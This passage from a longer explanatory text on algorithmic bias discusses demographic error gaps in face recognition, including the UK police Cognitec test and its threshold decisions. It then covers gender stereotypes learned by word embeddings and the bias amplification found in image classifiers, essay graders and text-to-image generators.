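Later experiments found other causes in the photographs. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) noted that women's hair more often covers part of the face. When the researchers compared images with equal amounts of visible face, women no longer had clearly more false negatives. Makeup also mattered, since it can make one person look different from day to day. The researchers attributed the remaining false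 positives to women's faces being more alike on average. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the gap disappeared when the test images were balanced for how hair covered the face.

For race, the evidence that training data matter is stronger but also mixed. Klare and colleagues reported in 2012 that training on a single racial group generally improved accuracy for that group. Yet two of the algorithms they tested used no training data, because people had designed the comparison method by hand. Those algorithms were also less accurate for Black people, women and young adults, so something besides training data must have contributed.

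*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam et al., 2021) found that networks trained only on African faces had smaller accuracy gaps between races than networks trained on equal numbers of faces from each race. A balanced dataset is therefore not necessarily the fairest one. A network may need more examples from some groups than from others to tell their members apart equally well.

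"Balanced" can also mean several things. Wu and colleagues raised the share of Adience images showing dark-skinned people from about 4% to 31% by making altered copies of existing photographs. The copies give the group more weight in the loss but add no new people to the training data.

Cameras are another cause. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that manufacturers often set default exposure for lighter skin, so photographs of darker faces can have less usable detail. Cook and colleagues (2019) studied eleven commercial systems in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*. People with darker skin got lower similarity scores when matched with their own earlier photographs, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the camera system. Better cameras would reduce these errors, but a more varied training set might not.

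### The UK police database

The threshold also matters, and British police had to decide how strict to make theirs. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera or a phone, software from the German company Cognitec searches the database and lists similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

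On 4 December 2025 the government published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a report on its test of the Cognitec software. The laboratory took existing pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. These were divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women, with about 30,000 photographs in each of the six groups.

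When a volunteer's own photograph was in the collection, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared when the laboratory removed the volunteer's photograph, so the correct result was no match. The false positive rate here is the share of those searches that returned a match above the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
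| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people. Among Black people, there was a very large difference between women and men. False positives were rare among people over 41. The strictest threshold removed false positives in every group but made the software miss more true matches. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

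The press reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is imprecise, because the 0.1% rate for white women represents only about one false positive, and the rate for Black women comes from 60 people. But the difference is far too large to be chance. At looser thresholds the ratio falls, to about five at 0.70, while the gap in percentage points keeps growing.

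These rates would differ in the real database, which is about 100 times the size of the test collection. More photographs mean more chances of a false match. The volunteers' pictures were also sharper than many that police obtain. And the groups make up unequal shares of arrests. From 2020 to 2022, Black women accounted for about 1% of arrests in the three ethnic groups, and white men for 69%.

A false match mainly affects the person in the database, whom police may then investigate, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the unknown suspects had the same demographic makeup as people who were arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top false matches, despite being 1% of the suspects, and white men made up 29%. The test collection had equal numbers of people from each group, which probably inflates the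 share of Black women. But with the same collection and no threshold, their share was only 4%, so the threshold itself increased the imbalance.

### The stricter threshold

Police chiefs knew of the problem more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the chiefs learned in September 2024 that false matches were more likely for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. A month later the council reversed the decision because forces had complained about getting fewer leads.

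It isn't clear how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches, yet police lost three quarters of their results. Either many of those results were false, or true matches scored much lower with real police pictures than with the volunteers' pictures. We can't tell which from the police documents, because they include only the number of potential matches, not how many were correct.

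The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, would not tell the reporters which threshold police were using. But its *Summary* (2025) of the test states that the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches at the operational setting. If this refers to the laboratory's figures, the threshold was probably no higher than 0.80. At 0.80, the software wrongly returned a match in about a tenth of searches for Black women.

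The same summary describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It emphasizes that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check every result, and that police must find other evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test how well these checks work. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

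Home Office tests in 2022, before the September 2024 warning, had found more false positives among women and differences between racial groups. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police.

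Outsiders can't see Cognitec's training data or training method, so they don't know what caused the bias in its software. A shortage of Black women in the data is only one possibility. The test's reference collection had equal numbers from each group, so a surplus of Black women in it can't explain the false matches of Black women. Skin tone alone is also an unlikely explanation, since Black men had so few false positives at 0.80. Biometric Update adds that the software police were using dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has since released several better versions.

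### Changes in 2026

The ICO audited several police forces' use of facial recognition in 2026. Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In August the ICO urged forces to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026).

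On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a dedicated law on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office had expected to bring a replacement for the Cognitec algorithm into use in 2026, but it will now be available to forces from 2027.

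The announcement describes the new algorithm as "without bias". A year earlier, the Home Office had claimed only that police could use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. That is a weaker claim, because a test on a few hundred people can miss real differences. The old algorithm also met that standard for false positives at a threshold of 0.85. Its false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory found no statistically significant difference.

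## Word vectors that learned stereotypes from text

Women appear often in news stories and web pages, unlike in some collections of face photographs, but models trained on such text still learned to associate women with nursing and interior design, and men with surgery and architecture. The models learned these associations from which words tend to appear near each other, without anyone labeling examples with them.

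To calculate with words, software first turns each one into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long, called a word vector or word embedding. The list summarizes which other words appear near that word in a large body of text. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "patient" and "hospital", so their vectors are similar, and a program that ranks web pages or reads résumés can treat the two words as related even if no programmer has specified the connection. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

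### From neighboring words to vectors

In 2013 Google researchers released word2vec, a program for learning word vectors. One of its methods, skip-gram, gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is a neighbor. The vectors start out random, and the program adjusts them as it works through the text. Each time it finds "ward" near "nurse", it moves the vector for "nurse" a little towards the neighbor vector for "ward", and away from the neighbor vectors of a few words it picks at random. These steps lower a loss that measures how badly the vectors predict which words appear together. If "she" also often appears near "ward", the vector for "she" moves towards the same neighbor vector, so "nurse" and "she" can end up close together even if they never appear in the same sentence.

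What the vectors learn is closely related to a simple count. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) describes a 2014 result by Levy and Goldberg, who showed that skip-gram training approximates a table of pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a word w and a neighbor c,

PMI(w, c) = log( p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) )

where p(w, c) is the share of all word–neighbor pairs in the text that consist of w and c, and p(w) and p(c) are the shares that contain each of them. PMI is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance would produce, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. Multiplying the vector for "nurse" by the neighbor vector for "ward" gives roughly their PMI, minus a constant. The original proof assumed that each vector had at least as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary, as *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes, though later work relaxed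 this. Real vectors have around 300 numbers for a vocabulary that can run to millions of words, so they keep only the strongest patterns in the table. GloVe, another popular method, fits the logarithms of the counts instead.

Suppose a text has 32 sentences, such as "She walked to the ward" and "The mechanic walked to the garage". The table shows how often each subject goes to each place, with the PMI in brackets.

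| Subject | ward | garage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| she | 6 (0.41) | 2 (−0.69) |
| he | 2 (−0.69) | 6 (0.41) |
| nurse | 7 (0.56) | 1 (−1.39) |
| mechanic | 1 (−1.39) | 7 (0.56) |

"Nurse" is the subject of a quarter of the sentences and "ward" ends half of them, so we would expect them to share 4 sentences by chance. They share 7, which gives a PMI of ln(7/4), or 0.56. If we use the two PMI values in each row as that word's vector, the cosine between "nurse" and "she" is 0.99, and between "nurse" and "he" it is −0.79. No sentence mentions a nurse and a woman together or says that nursing is women's work, and every sentence could be true. The cosines are extreme because the example has only two places. Real vectors are built from thousands of neighboring words, so the differences are much smaller.

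This indirect evidence can reveal associations that direct counts miss. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse", because writers often leave out what readers will assume. Counting such pairs would wrongly suggest that "nurse" is associated with men, but in the word vectors they studied, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

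### A direction for gender

Word vectors had become famous for solving analogies. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the one for "woman", the result is close to the vector for "queen". By 2016, according to Bolukbasi and colleagues, there were "hundreds or thousands" of papers about word vectors and their uses, and none had recognized how sexist the vectors were. Ben Schmidt had described the problem and proposed a remedy in a blog post in October 2015. The first prominent study of bias in word2vec came about three years after its release, when companies were already using word vectors widely.

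Bolukbasi's team studied word vectors that Google had trained on news articles. The vectors were high-quality, publicly available and easy to build into other software. Professional journalists wrote many of the articles, so one might have hoped for little gender bias. The team took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The differences lay mostly along a single direction, which the team called the gender direction. They measured a word's bias by how far its vector extends along that direction.

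They also ranked occupations on the line from "she" to "he". The occupations closest to "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those closest to "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". The rankings correlated at 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. The rankings also correlated at 0.81 with those from GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so the pattern was not specific to Google's news collection or to word2vec.

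The team then used a program to find pairs of words that differ in the same direction as "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers judged each of the best 150 pairs. At least half the workers considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and at least half considered 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

### What the analogy search left out

The analogy in the paper's title came from a different, standard search. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …", the program looks for the word d that maximizes

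cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, computer programmer)

The usual code for completing analogies does not allow any of the three input words as the answer. This makes sense for "man is to king as woman is to …", where the answer should be a different word. But an unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to …" would presumably be "doctor", which the code can't return. Bolukbasi and colleagues mentioned the exclusion in an appendix, but many people who repeated the examples did not know about it.

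In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) ran the search on the same Google News vectors without the restriction. It returned "doctor" instead of "gynecologist" (or "nurse", when the question used "he" and "she") and "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker".

That does not make the vectors neutral. The difference between "woman" and "man" is usually small compared with the distance from one word to the next, so without the restriction the search tends to return the word it started from. It returns "doctor" for much the same reason that it completes "man is to king as woman is to …" with "king". Removing the restriction lowered accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 74% to 21%. Neither version of the search is a good test for bias.

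The results of the pair search that Bolukbasi's team designed also depended on its settings. The search covered only the 50,000 most common words, which excluded "gynecologist", at number 51,839. By changing the vocabulary size and how similar the two words had to be, Nissim and colleagues could get "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist" as the counterpart of "doctor". "Gynecologist" may reflect the gender of the patients rather than that of the doctors.

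Researchers can also find what they expect. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper that reported that black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police. The analogies had accidentally been run backwards, and the search had matched "Caucasian" to "criminal". Later versions of the paper corrected the error. Nissim and colleagues stress that word vectors do contain human biases, and that their objection is to using analogies as the evidence.

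### The word association test

Soon after Bolukbasi's study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced a test that doesn't depend on finding a single best answer. It is adapted from psychology's implicit association test, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists use the difference in speed to measure association. The researchers used the cosine between word vectors in place of speed.

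Let X and Y be two sets of words to compare, such as science words and arts words, and let A and B be two sets of attributes, such as male and female words. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

and the overall effect size is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s across X and Y)

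Here a positive d would mean that science words lean more towards male words than arts words do. Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors that others had trained on 840 billion words of web text. The table compares some of their results with those from people.

| Words compared | Attributes | d in people | d in word vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
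| European American names, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Math, arts | male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The researchers reproduced every human result they tried, but they tried only tests of general social attitudes for which word lists already existed. They also tested names from an experiment with identical résumés, in which applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In the word vectors, the European American names were again closer to pleasant words than the African American names were.

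The two columns of d are not directly comparable, because one describes variation among people and the other describes variation among words. A large d also doesn't necessarily mean a strong association. If every science word leans towards male words by 0.01 and every arts word leans towards female words by 0.01, d is about 2, the highest value possible, and it would be the same if they leaned by 0.3. So the 1.81 for careers and families shows that the vectors separate male names from female names very consistently, but not by how much. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) gives another reason for caution, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

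Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors with employment statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the association correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with the name who were women.

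### Tracing the bias to particular articles

These tests show that vectors contain associations, but not which parts of the text produced them. To measure one article's contribution, a researcher could delete it, train new vectors, and see how much d changed. Doing this for each of more than a million articles would take far too long. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues found a way to estimate the change without retraining.

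They worked with GloVe, whose loss depends on a table of how often words appear near each other. Deleting an article lowers some of those counts, which shifts the point where the loss is smallest. If the neighbor vectors stay fixed, the new vector for a word is approximately

new vector = old vector − H⁻¹ × (slope without the article − slope with it)

where the slopes are those of the word's part of the loss at the old vector, and H is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the slope changes as the vector moves. The calculation is quick because it is only necessary for words that appear both in the article and in the association test.

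The researchers tried this on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and on a simplified version of Wikipedia. Even on the same text, the similarities between a few words can differ considerably from one training run to the next, which hides the effect of removing a single article. The researchers therefore removed whole sets of articles and retrained. Their estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the changes measured after retraining.

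With all the New York Times articles included, d for science and arts was 1.14 in the male direction. Removing 1,000 carefully chosen articles, or 0.07% of the total, reversed its sign. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe also lowered d in word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11. The vectors still solved ordinary analogies about as well as before. Removing random articles from the newspaper collection made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the text causes the association, because the researchers changed only the text and predicted the result in advance.

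Most of the influential articles make intuitive sense. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among those that reduced the bias most. Those that increased it included obituaries of male scientists and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list made up almost entirely of men. The obituaries and the list could increase the bias without containing a false or prejudiced sentence. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words. They affected the bias indirectly, in the same way that "nurse" became connected with "she" in the ward example.

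Brunet and colleagues found that a few articles can move the vector of a rare word a long way, and that d, an average over a small set of words, moves with it. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their parts of the test. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 0.07% of the newspaper contained all its bias. Somebody could also exploit the test's sensitivity to rare words to make a biased set of vectors pass.

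### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a remedy that leaves the text alone and edits the finished vectors. For each word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtract the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction, and then restore its length to 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

Here g is the gender direction, with length 1. Words that are about gender by definition, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", remain different from each other, but the method adjusts each pair so that both words are equally close to every neutral word. For example, "babysit" is then no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". When the researchers repeated their search for pairs, the share that crowd workers judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity and analogies.

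In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed how much bias remained after debiasing. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. A clustering program divided the words into two groups using only their vectors, and its groups matched the male and female lists for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and 92.5% after. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested whether it could predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others. It was 98% accurate on the original vectors and 89% accurate on the debiased ones. A second debiasing method, which tries to confine gender to one number in each vector during training, did worse, as the classifier was 97% accurate on its vectors.

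This is because the gender component that the edit removes is usually small. Among 327 occupations, the average size of the cosine with the gender direction was only 0.08. Removing a component of that size leaves 99.7% of a vector's length and changes the similarity between two such words by less than 0.01. "Nurse" ends up equally far from "he" and "she", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which the original vectors also placed on the female side. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about this problem, which they called indirect bias. They had found, for example, that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". Their edit improved that case, but they did not measure how much indirect bias remained overall.

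Proxies still reveal gender, just as they revealed group membership after the group column was deleted in the hiring example. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé-screening model could learn from past decisions to favor stereotypically male words, then extend that preference to nearby words, even though none of them is closer to "he" than to "she".

Some of what the classifier recovered was probably subject matter. The most male words included "teammates" and "training camp", and the most female included "diets" and "sew". Any vectors that keep the meanings of these words will also keep sports terms near each other, which makes the bias harder to remove without damaging the vectors. An applicant could still be at a disadvantage because their résumé mentions a hobby associated with one gender.

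### Whether the associations are accurate

Some people think there is little to fix because the vectors describe the world as it is, and anyone who dislikes the description should change the world. The correlation of 0.90 with employment figures is the best evidence for this position. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) adds further evidence. It trained separate vectors on Twitter posts from US states and 99 countries, and found that some of the vectors' gender biases were associated with real gaps between men and women in those places.

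The evidence that the vectors are accurate is weaker than it looks, however. A correlation measures whether occupations fall in the right order along a line, so it would still be 0.90 if the text exaggerated every difference twofold. Vectors can also be right or wrong about the share of women among nurses, but some associations have no such fact to match, since no statistic could show that African American names are less pleasant than European American ones.

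Even an accurate association can do harm when software uses it to make a decision. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory has 127 nearly identical student pages. A search engine that uses word vectors might rank John's page above Mary's because "computer programmer" is closer to male names than to female ones. Most programmers are men, but everyone in the directory is already known to study computer science, so that fact adds no information about Mary. If the two pages are otherwise identical, even a tiny difference in how close each name is to the search term decides their order every time.

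Critics of the vectors disagree about whether to remove the biases or restrict how systems use them. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that the information that most programmers are men could be useful in some applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality and using edited vectors as much as possible. Narayanan, one of Caliskan's co-authors, argues in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" the biases. He would treat them as part of the language and have developers state explicitly what a system may and may not do with them. Gonen and Goldberg's results support Narayanan's approach, at least for decisions about people, because developers who rely on edited vectors may wrongly believe that the gender information is gone. But somebody must write and check such rules for every application, and developers rarely know everything their application's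 vectors contain.

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that text reflects the facts roughly accurately. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, tested this using age stereotypes, which are easier to check than most. In US census data from the past decade, occupations with more women do not have younger workers. The data also show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce, but there is a strong one in text. They measured how male and how old the terms for 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", appear in the vectors inside GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The two measures correlated at 0.87. The pattern held in eight other models, including word2vec and GloVe.

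The comparison isn't exact, because many of the categories are social roles that the census doesn't cover. For word2vec and GloVe, one of the words that defined the older end of the scale was "senior", which also describes rank, so the result may partly reflect an association between men and high positions in the text. The age associations in GPT-2 Large also predicted real ages in the census to some extent. But it's hard to call a correlation of 0.87 accurate when the census shows none. A developer who treats such text as a record of the world introduces measurement bias, in addition to any historical bias the text records correctly.

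Pictures showed a similar pattern. Guilbeault and colleagues analyzed about 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and women looked younger than men on all five sites. In the film database IMDb, which gives actual birth dates, the women were 6.5 years younger on average. That gap may reflect whom the entertainment industry hires. The images for sales occupations are harder to explain, because the men in them looked older than the women, although women in those jobs are older according to the census.

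The researchers also asked 459 Americans to search Google for images and estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Those who picked an image of a woman in the occupation guessed ages 1.75 years lower than a control group that searched for unrelated things such as apples, and those who picked a man guessed 0.64 years higher. Participants chose their own images, so their existing beliefs may explain part of the difference between these two groups. In another test, ChatGPT, using a 2024 model, wrote 34,560 résumés for fictitious applicants. For the same occupations, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them almost a year less experience.

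## Models more skewed than their data

The text and pictures in the age study exaggerated differences that are small or absent in the census. Training can exaggerate them further, making a model's output more skewed between groups than the data it learned from. Researchers call this bias amplification. It seems odd at first, because training pushes a model to match its data, as in the earlier example of 100 identical applicants, where the score settled at exactly the share who had been accepted.

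### Who is cooking

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured the effect in two collections of labeled photographs. In imSitu, the labels record an activity and who or what takes part in it. The researchers kept about 60,000 pictures covering 212 human activities. In MS-COCO, the labels list objects such as forks and keyboards, and the researchers took each person's sex from the captions. Their models predicted the person's sex together with the activity or objects, so a guess about one could influence the other.

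For an activity o and a group g, their bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / (c(o, men) + c(o, women))

where c counts the pictures that show both. They calculated the score from the training labels and again from the model's predictions on new pictures. Amplification is the increase for whichever sex was already in the majority. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the predictions.

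The average increase was 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. It was larger where the data were already very skewed, at 7.2 and 8.1 points. The share of women among people "serving" rose from 60% to 88%, and "tuning", which had been 88% male, became entirely male. But only 46% of activities and 66% of objects showed any amplification.

To reduce the amplification, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions for a whole batch of pictures without changing the model itself. If the share of women among the predicted cooks was more than 5 points above the training share, their algorithm slightly lowered the score for "woman cooking" and ran the predictions again, up to 100 times. This mostly changes predictions for pictures where the top answers had nearly equal scores. On the test pictures, average amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects,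 and accuracy dropped by less than 0.2 points.

In the cooking pictures, however, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%. Even a perfect correction would have stopped at 33%, the share in the training data, because the method is designed to match that data, not to make the shares of men and women equal. It also assumes that new pictures have the same mix of people as the training pictures.

### Guesses and cut-offs

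Suppose a model recognizes that someone is cooking but can't see the person's face. If 67% of cooks are women, always answering "woman" is right 67% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 67% of the pictures would keep the original proportions but be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). A model that recognized the sex of half the cooks and called the rest women would label about one in six cooks as men, close to what Zhao and colleagues found. Their measure of skew would also rise if the model mistook other pictures of women for cooking.

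A cut-off does the same thing to scores. In the hiring example, the club model scored qualified members 0.77 and qualified non-members 0.53. The table shows how qualified applicants fare when an employer uses these scores in different ways.

| Decision | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past panel | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Lottery, with the score as the chance of acceptance | 75% | 55% | 19 points |
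| Everyone above 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Everyone above 0.6 | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| The 1,300 highest scores, with ties broken at random | 93% | 37% | 56 points |

With a cut-off of 0.6, every club member passes and nobody else does, so the gap is much wider than the panel's. The employer also accepts fewer people than the panel did, but this only partly explains the wider gap. In the last row it accepts 1,300, as the panel did, and the gap still nearly doubles. The same model can therefore narrow or widen a gap, depending on a number somebody chooses after training.

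### When the group is easier to recognize than the answer

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues used artificial groups to find out when amplification occurs. They took standard collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and objects, and randomly labelled half of the categories positive and the other half negative. They then created two groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, and leaving the rest normal. In one setting they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, so that knowing the group helped predict the label without determining it.

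They used a measure that Wang and Russakovsky had designed to separate the effect of the group on the predicted label from the reverse effect. For each group a and label t, it takes

Δ = P(the model predicts t | a) − P(the true label is t | a)

and counts the change as positive if it adds to the bias in the data and negative if it reduces it. The measure is the average of these changes. With the 0.6 cut-off in the hiring example, acceptance rises by 10 points in A and falls by 40 in B. Both changes widen the gap, so the amplification is 25 points.

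The networks consistently amplified the bias in their data, except when the data contained no bias or when the group completely determined the label and amplification was impossible. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks were already accurate on pictures with the usual label for their group but did very badly on the exceptions. As training continued, they got better at the exceptions and amplification declined, although it rose slightly again near the end.

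Hall and colleagues suspected that this happened because inversion is easier to recognize than a picture's subject. To test this, they swapped the roles, so that the network predicted whether a picture was inverted and the subject determined the group. Early in training, the predictions were now less biased than the data. In another experiment, they overlaid two pictures, one showing the group and the other the class, and varied how visible each was. The networks reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when that picture was much more visible than the class picture.

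Changing the earlier example of a strong shortcut and a weak sign of disease shows how this can happen. The strong signal x₁ now represents the group. It is still +3 or −3, but its sign matches the label's in only 80% of cases. The weak signal x₂ now represents the class and still always equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The prediction is again w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero, and each step moves them by a twentieth of the slope of the average squared error.

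After one step, w₁ is 0.18 and w₂ is 0.10. For an exception with a positive label, the prediction is −0.54 + 0.10 = −0.44, which is wrong. For the first seven steps, the model classifies every case by group alone, so it gives the positive label to all of one group and none of the other, compared with 80% and 20% in the data. At the eighth step, w₂ outweighs the group signal, and every prediction is correct from then on. If a developer stops training before that step, the model remains more skewed than its data. In the earlier example the shortcut kept its weight, but here the exceptions gradually push w₁ back to zero.

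The simplicity bias described earlier gives real networks a similar order of learning. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more study of how models change during training, describes work showing that networks learn differences between the averages of classes before they learn more complicated patterns. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites theoretical work in which groups that differ in how varied they are, or in how far they lie from the overall average, can end up with unequal results even if group and label are unrelated. Removing a correlation between group and label from the data may therefore not be enough to prevent unequal results.

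Hall and colleagues found that amplification also depends on the size of the network, and was lowest in networks of medium capacity. They suggest that small networks must rely on easy features, while large ones can use group membership to become more confident in their answers. Once the training set passed a certain size, adding more data reduced amplification. Developers can search for the settings that amplify bias least, but they need to know each person's group to do so, and those settings were not quite the most accurate ones.

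Their groups were artificial, but photographs of people show a related pattern. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) found that a person's sex influenced the other predictions more when the person took up more of the picture, with a correlation of 0.89 on the usual measure. This is presumably because sex is then easier to recognize.

### Test answers by English learners

Amplification also occurs when software grades written tests. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied short answers from California's eighth-grade science test, which human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of all answers. For each of five questions, the researchers trained a language model on only about 1,400 answers, to imitate a test with little data.

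Human raters had already given the top score to a larger share of the other students. The models widened this gap for all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 3% to 9% of the original gap. Wang and colleagues show that the increase is equal to

(FP for others − FP for learners) + (FN for learners − FN for others)

where FP is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score, and FN is the share it wrongly lowers from it. If a model made both mistakes equally often in the two groups, the gap would stay the same however inaccurate the model was.

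The researchers' explanation is that good answers by English learners are so rare that they barely affect the loss, so the model learns to associate high scores with other students' phrasing. To counter this, they had GPT-4o rewrite other students' best answers in the style of English learners. Adding 20 of these to the training data cut the average amplification from 1.2 points to 0.7, with little change in accuracy. Repeating the learners' own top-scoring answers made almost no difference. These results only partly support the explanation, because on one question neither the synthetic answers nor 20 additional real ones helped. The researchers also treated the human scores as correct, so they couldn't detect any bias among the raters.

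### Engineers in generated pictures

An image generator produces a new picture each time instead of choosing the likeliest answer, so it has no obvious reason to turn a majority into near-unanimity. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion with its training data, a public collection of captioned web images called LAION. They used 62 occupations and four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, their measure was

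|G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training data but only 10% of those Stable Diffusion produced, which gives an amplification of 15 points.

Most of the apparent amplification came from the wording of captions. People tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. In LAION, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated it, compared with 30% for male ones. The researchers' prompts never mentioned sex, so they more closely resembled the captions that leave it out. Women made up only 10% of the engineers with such captions, the same share as in the generated pictures. The same job title can also refer to different jobs in the captions and the generated pictures. "President" in LAION often meant the head of a company or club, while the generator usually produced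 a national leader.

| Training pictures and prompts compared | Average amplification |
| --- | --- |
| Any caption that names the occupation, short prompts | 12.6 points |
| Captions that don't mention sex, short prompts | 8.7 points |
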